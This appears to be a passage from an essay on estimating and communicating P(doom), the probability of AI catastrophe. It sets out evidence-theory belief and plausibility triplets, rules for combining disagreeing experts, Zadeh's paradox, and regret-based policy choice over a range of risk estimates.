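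This is a good argument against a minister who announces a 10% risk and can't explain the figure. It is a weaker argument against restrictions in general. A government that permits a dangerous technology because it believes the risk is small is also exposing people to a risk they may not have accepted, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

A reader commenting below the essay adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They would presumably answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a sensible default for most products, but it is less obviously right for AI, which some of its developers think could kill everyone.

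The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that people had no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper 20 years ahead. "We simply do not know," he concluded. *AI Doom Is Radically Uncertain* (Prassas, 2026) uses the passage to question whether percentages for AI doom mean anything. But Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had weighed the possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Britain was already rearming when he wrote this, two years before the war began.

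Refusing to give a number can also hide a judgement that the risk is low. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that people were right to adopt both. Alexander responds that if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, the situation would be radically uncertain, but the uncertainty would give people little reason to relax.

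Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument. One is to list 100 things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts to their religion or a home on Venus, and conclude that the chance that they want to kill us is only 1%. This approach runs into the partition problem again. Another is to assume safety until somebody proves danger. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

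Alexander doesn't answer one of Cowen's better points, which is that people who argue about AI risk for a long time may become too pessimistic, because it is easy to describe how AI might destroy everything and much harder to describe how a society would adapt to it. That is a reason to lower an estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to go without one. Cowen himself makes a rough estimate when he calls the risk "a distant possibility".

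Harford agrees that people need to talk seriously about how to stop AI from killing everyone, but he doubts that the "ritual exchange" of P(doom) estimates is a good way to begin. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have shown them that much of the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct P(doom) would still not know which systems to restrict or what to do about them.

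*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* gives the example of a person who sits down to play poker without knowing the rules. They could assign probabilities to what might happen next, but they would do better to ask how the game works. Probabilities become useful once the player has a reasonable model of the game. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how to model the problem, so they would probably learn more by discussing that first.

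Listeners may also mistake a guess for the result of a calculation, as the reaction to Hubinger's post suggested. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares a researcher who states a P(doom) to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that the figure was a guess.

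### Belief and plausibility

One way to avoid misleading people is to report how much evidence lies behind a number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends evidence theory for this purpose. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- Your **belief** in a star is 1/6, because you know of one side that has a star.
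- The **plausibility** of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one.
- A reasonable **probability** is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], where *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C* and plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance.

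Two experts who both put AI catastrophe at 25% could therefore mean very different things.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet in the upper row claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is partly a matter of chance. An expert with the triplet in the lower row has hardly any evidence for or against catastrophe. A government might respond to the first with precautions and to the second with research. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who gave probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, could have had the same belief in catastrophe. If their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and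 about how much they didn't know. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell whether they did.

A triplet gives a fuller picture than a percentage, but it doesn't determine what odds to accept in a bet. When a decision requires a probability, the triplet has to be converted into one, and that means choosing how to treat the ignorance. Lohn's formula is one way to do this. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42%, and the probability in the lower row of the table from 25% to 49.9%. For someone with no evidence at all, [0, 0, 1], equal division gives 50%, while Lohn's formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

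### Combining experts who disagree

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts. Lohn takes one who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, and considers several ways to treat the remaining 85% and 80%. If all of it counts as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, then works as follows:

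1. Multiply the experts' certainties in catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
2. Multiply their certainties in no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. Add up the products in which they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.
4. Discard this conflict and divide what remains by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives 0.03/0.71 = 4.2% for catastrophe and 95.8% against.

One expert's ignorance is compatible with anything the other expert says, so the product of one expert's *C* and the other's *I* counts as support for catastrophe.

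The combined figure is well below both originals because the rule treats the experts as independent witnesses who each have evidence against catastrophe. It multiplies their odds, 15/85 and 20/80. This is reasonable if they have separate evidence, but if they both read the same survey, the rule counts it twice. For experts who interpret the same material differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of their figures and rescales the results, giving a figure between the two.

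| How to treat 15% and 20% | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest is evidence against; Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is evidence against; Yager's rule, which turns conflict into ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance; either rule | 32% | 100% |
| As in the top row, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% |
| The rest is evidence against, from shared sources; logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

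The same two statements produce beliefs from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chooses. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming and that some combinations give paradoxical results.

The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and puts the chance of a brain tumour at 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also puts the chance of a tumour at 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards every other combination as conflicting, then divides 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The result is complete certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

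Experts on AI could produce the same result. Suppose one is 99% certain that AI will stall below human level, another is 99% certain that it will become superhuman and obey us, and each gives the remaining 1% to extinction. Dempster's rule would combine their estimates into certainty of extinction.

The rule is more reasonable than it looks. Each doctor has declared the other's main diagnosis impossible, and if both are right about that, only the tumour is left. The mistake is to trust both doctors completely when they contradict each other. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, with 47% each for meningitis and concussion. This removes the paradox here, but someone has to decide how reliable the doctors are.

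Lohn's practical proposal doesn't depend on any of these rules. He wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers would still be guesses, and he notes that analysts have had less practice with such questions than with probabilities. But a minister could tell from the answers whether an expert's 25% reflected a detailed case or an almost complete lack of information.

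In *How to tempt fate without inviting catastrophe*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes how easily a catastrophe could happen from how probable it is, and would consider both. The footballer Harry Kane will probably score from a penalty, but there is a serious risk that he misses, because very little would have to go differently. By analogy, if one stolen password could turn an AI system into a weapon, the system is fragile even if a theft is unlikely. This helps engineers decide where to add a safeguard, but not how much to spend on it.

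### Ranges, and policies that suit a range

People can also state a range, such as 1% to 30%, without picking a point within it. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. A range shows the disagreement, but multiplying it by a number of lives doesn't give a single expected value, so people need another rule for making the decision.

Suppose an existential catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a government has three options. It can carry on as before at no cost, require safeguards, which cost 1 unit and cut the risk by 40%, or halt AI development, which costs 40 units in lost benefits and cuts the risk by 90%. The table shows each policy's cost plus the expected loss from catastrophe.

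| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Require safeguards | 1.1 | 7 | 61 | 181 |
| Halt development | 40 | 41 | 50 | 70 |

With a single probability, the government just picks the lowest number in one column. With a range from 0.01% to 30%, it has several options:

- **Reject only policies that are worse than some other policy at every probability in the range.** This is the most cautious use of a range, but here it rejects nothing, so the government still has no decision.
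- **Assume the highest probability in the range.** This always gives an answer, which is to halt development if the top of the range is above about 8%. But it ignores the rest of the range, so the most worried expert decides for everyone.
- **Minimise the largest possible regret**, meaning the gap between the chosen policy and whichever would have been best. Carrying on could turn out 230 units worse than the best policy, safeguards 111 and a halt 40, so the government should halt.

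Minimising regret is a common form of robust decision-making, which looks for policies that do tolerably well across a range of possibilities. The choice of policy still depends on disputed estimates of P(doom). If the top of the range were 10% instead of 30%, the largest regrets would be 50, 11 and 40, and minimising regret would favour safeguards. The choice changes when the top of the range passes about 16%, so people would argue about which high estimates to take seriously instead of which estimate is best.

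Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but say these should be beneficial on balance even if the risk is negligible. In the example, safeguards fail that test because, at a risk of 0.01%, they cost 1 unit and prevent an expected loss of only 0.04. They would pass if they also prevented about one unit of ordinary harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and many people who disagree about extinction could then support them. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asks whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. At 30%, safeguards are much better than nothing but leave an expected loss more than twice that of a halt, and a government that adopts only measures everyone can accept will never choose the halt.
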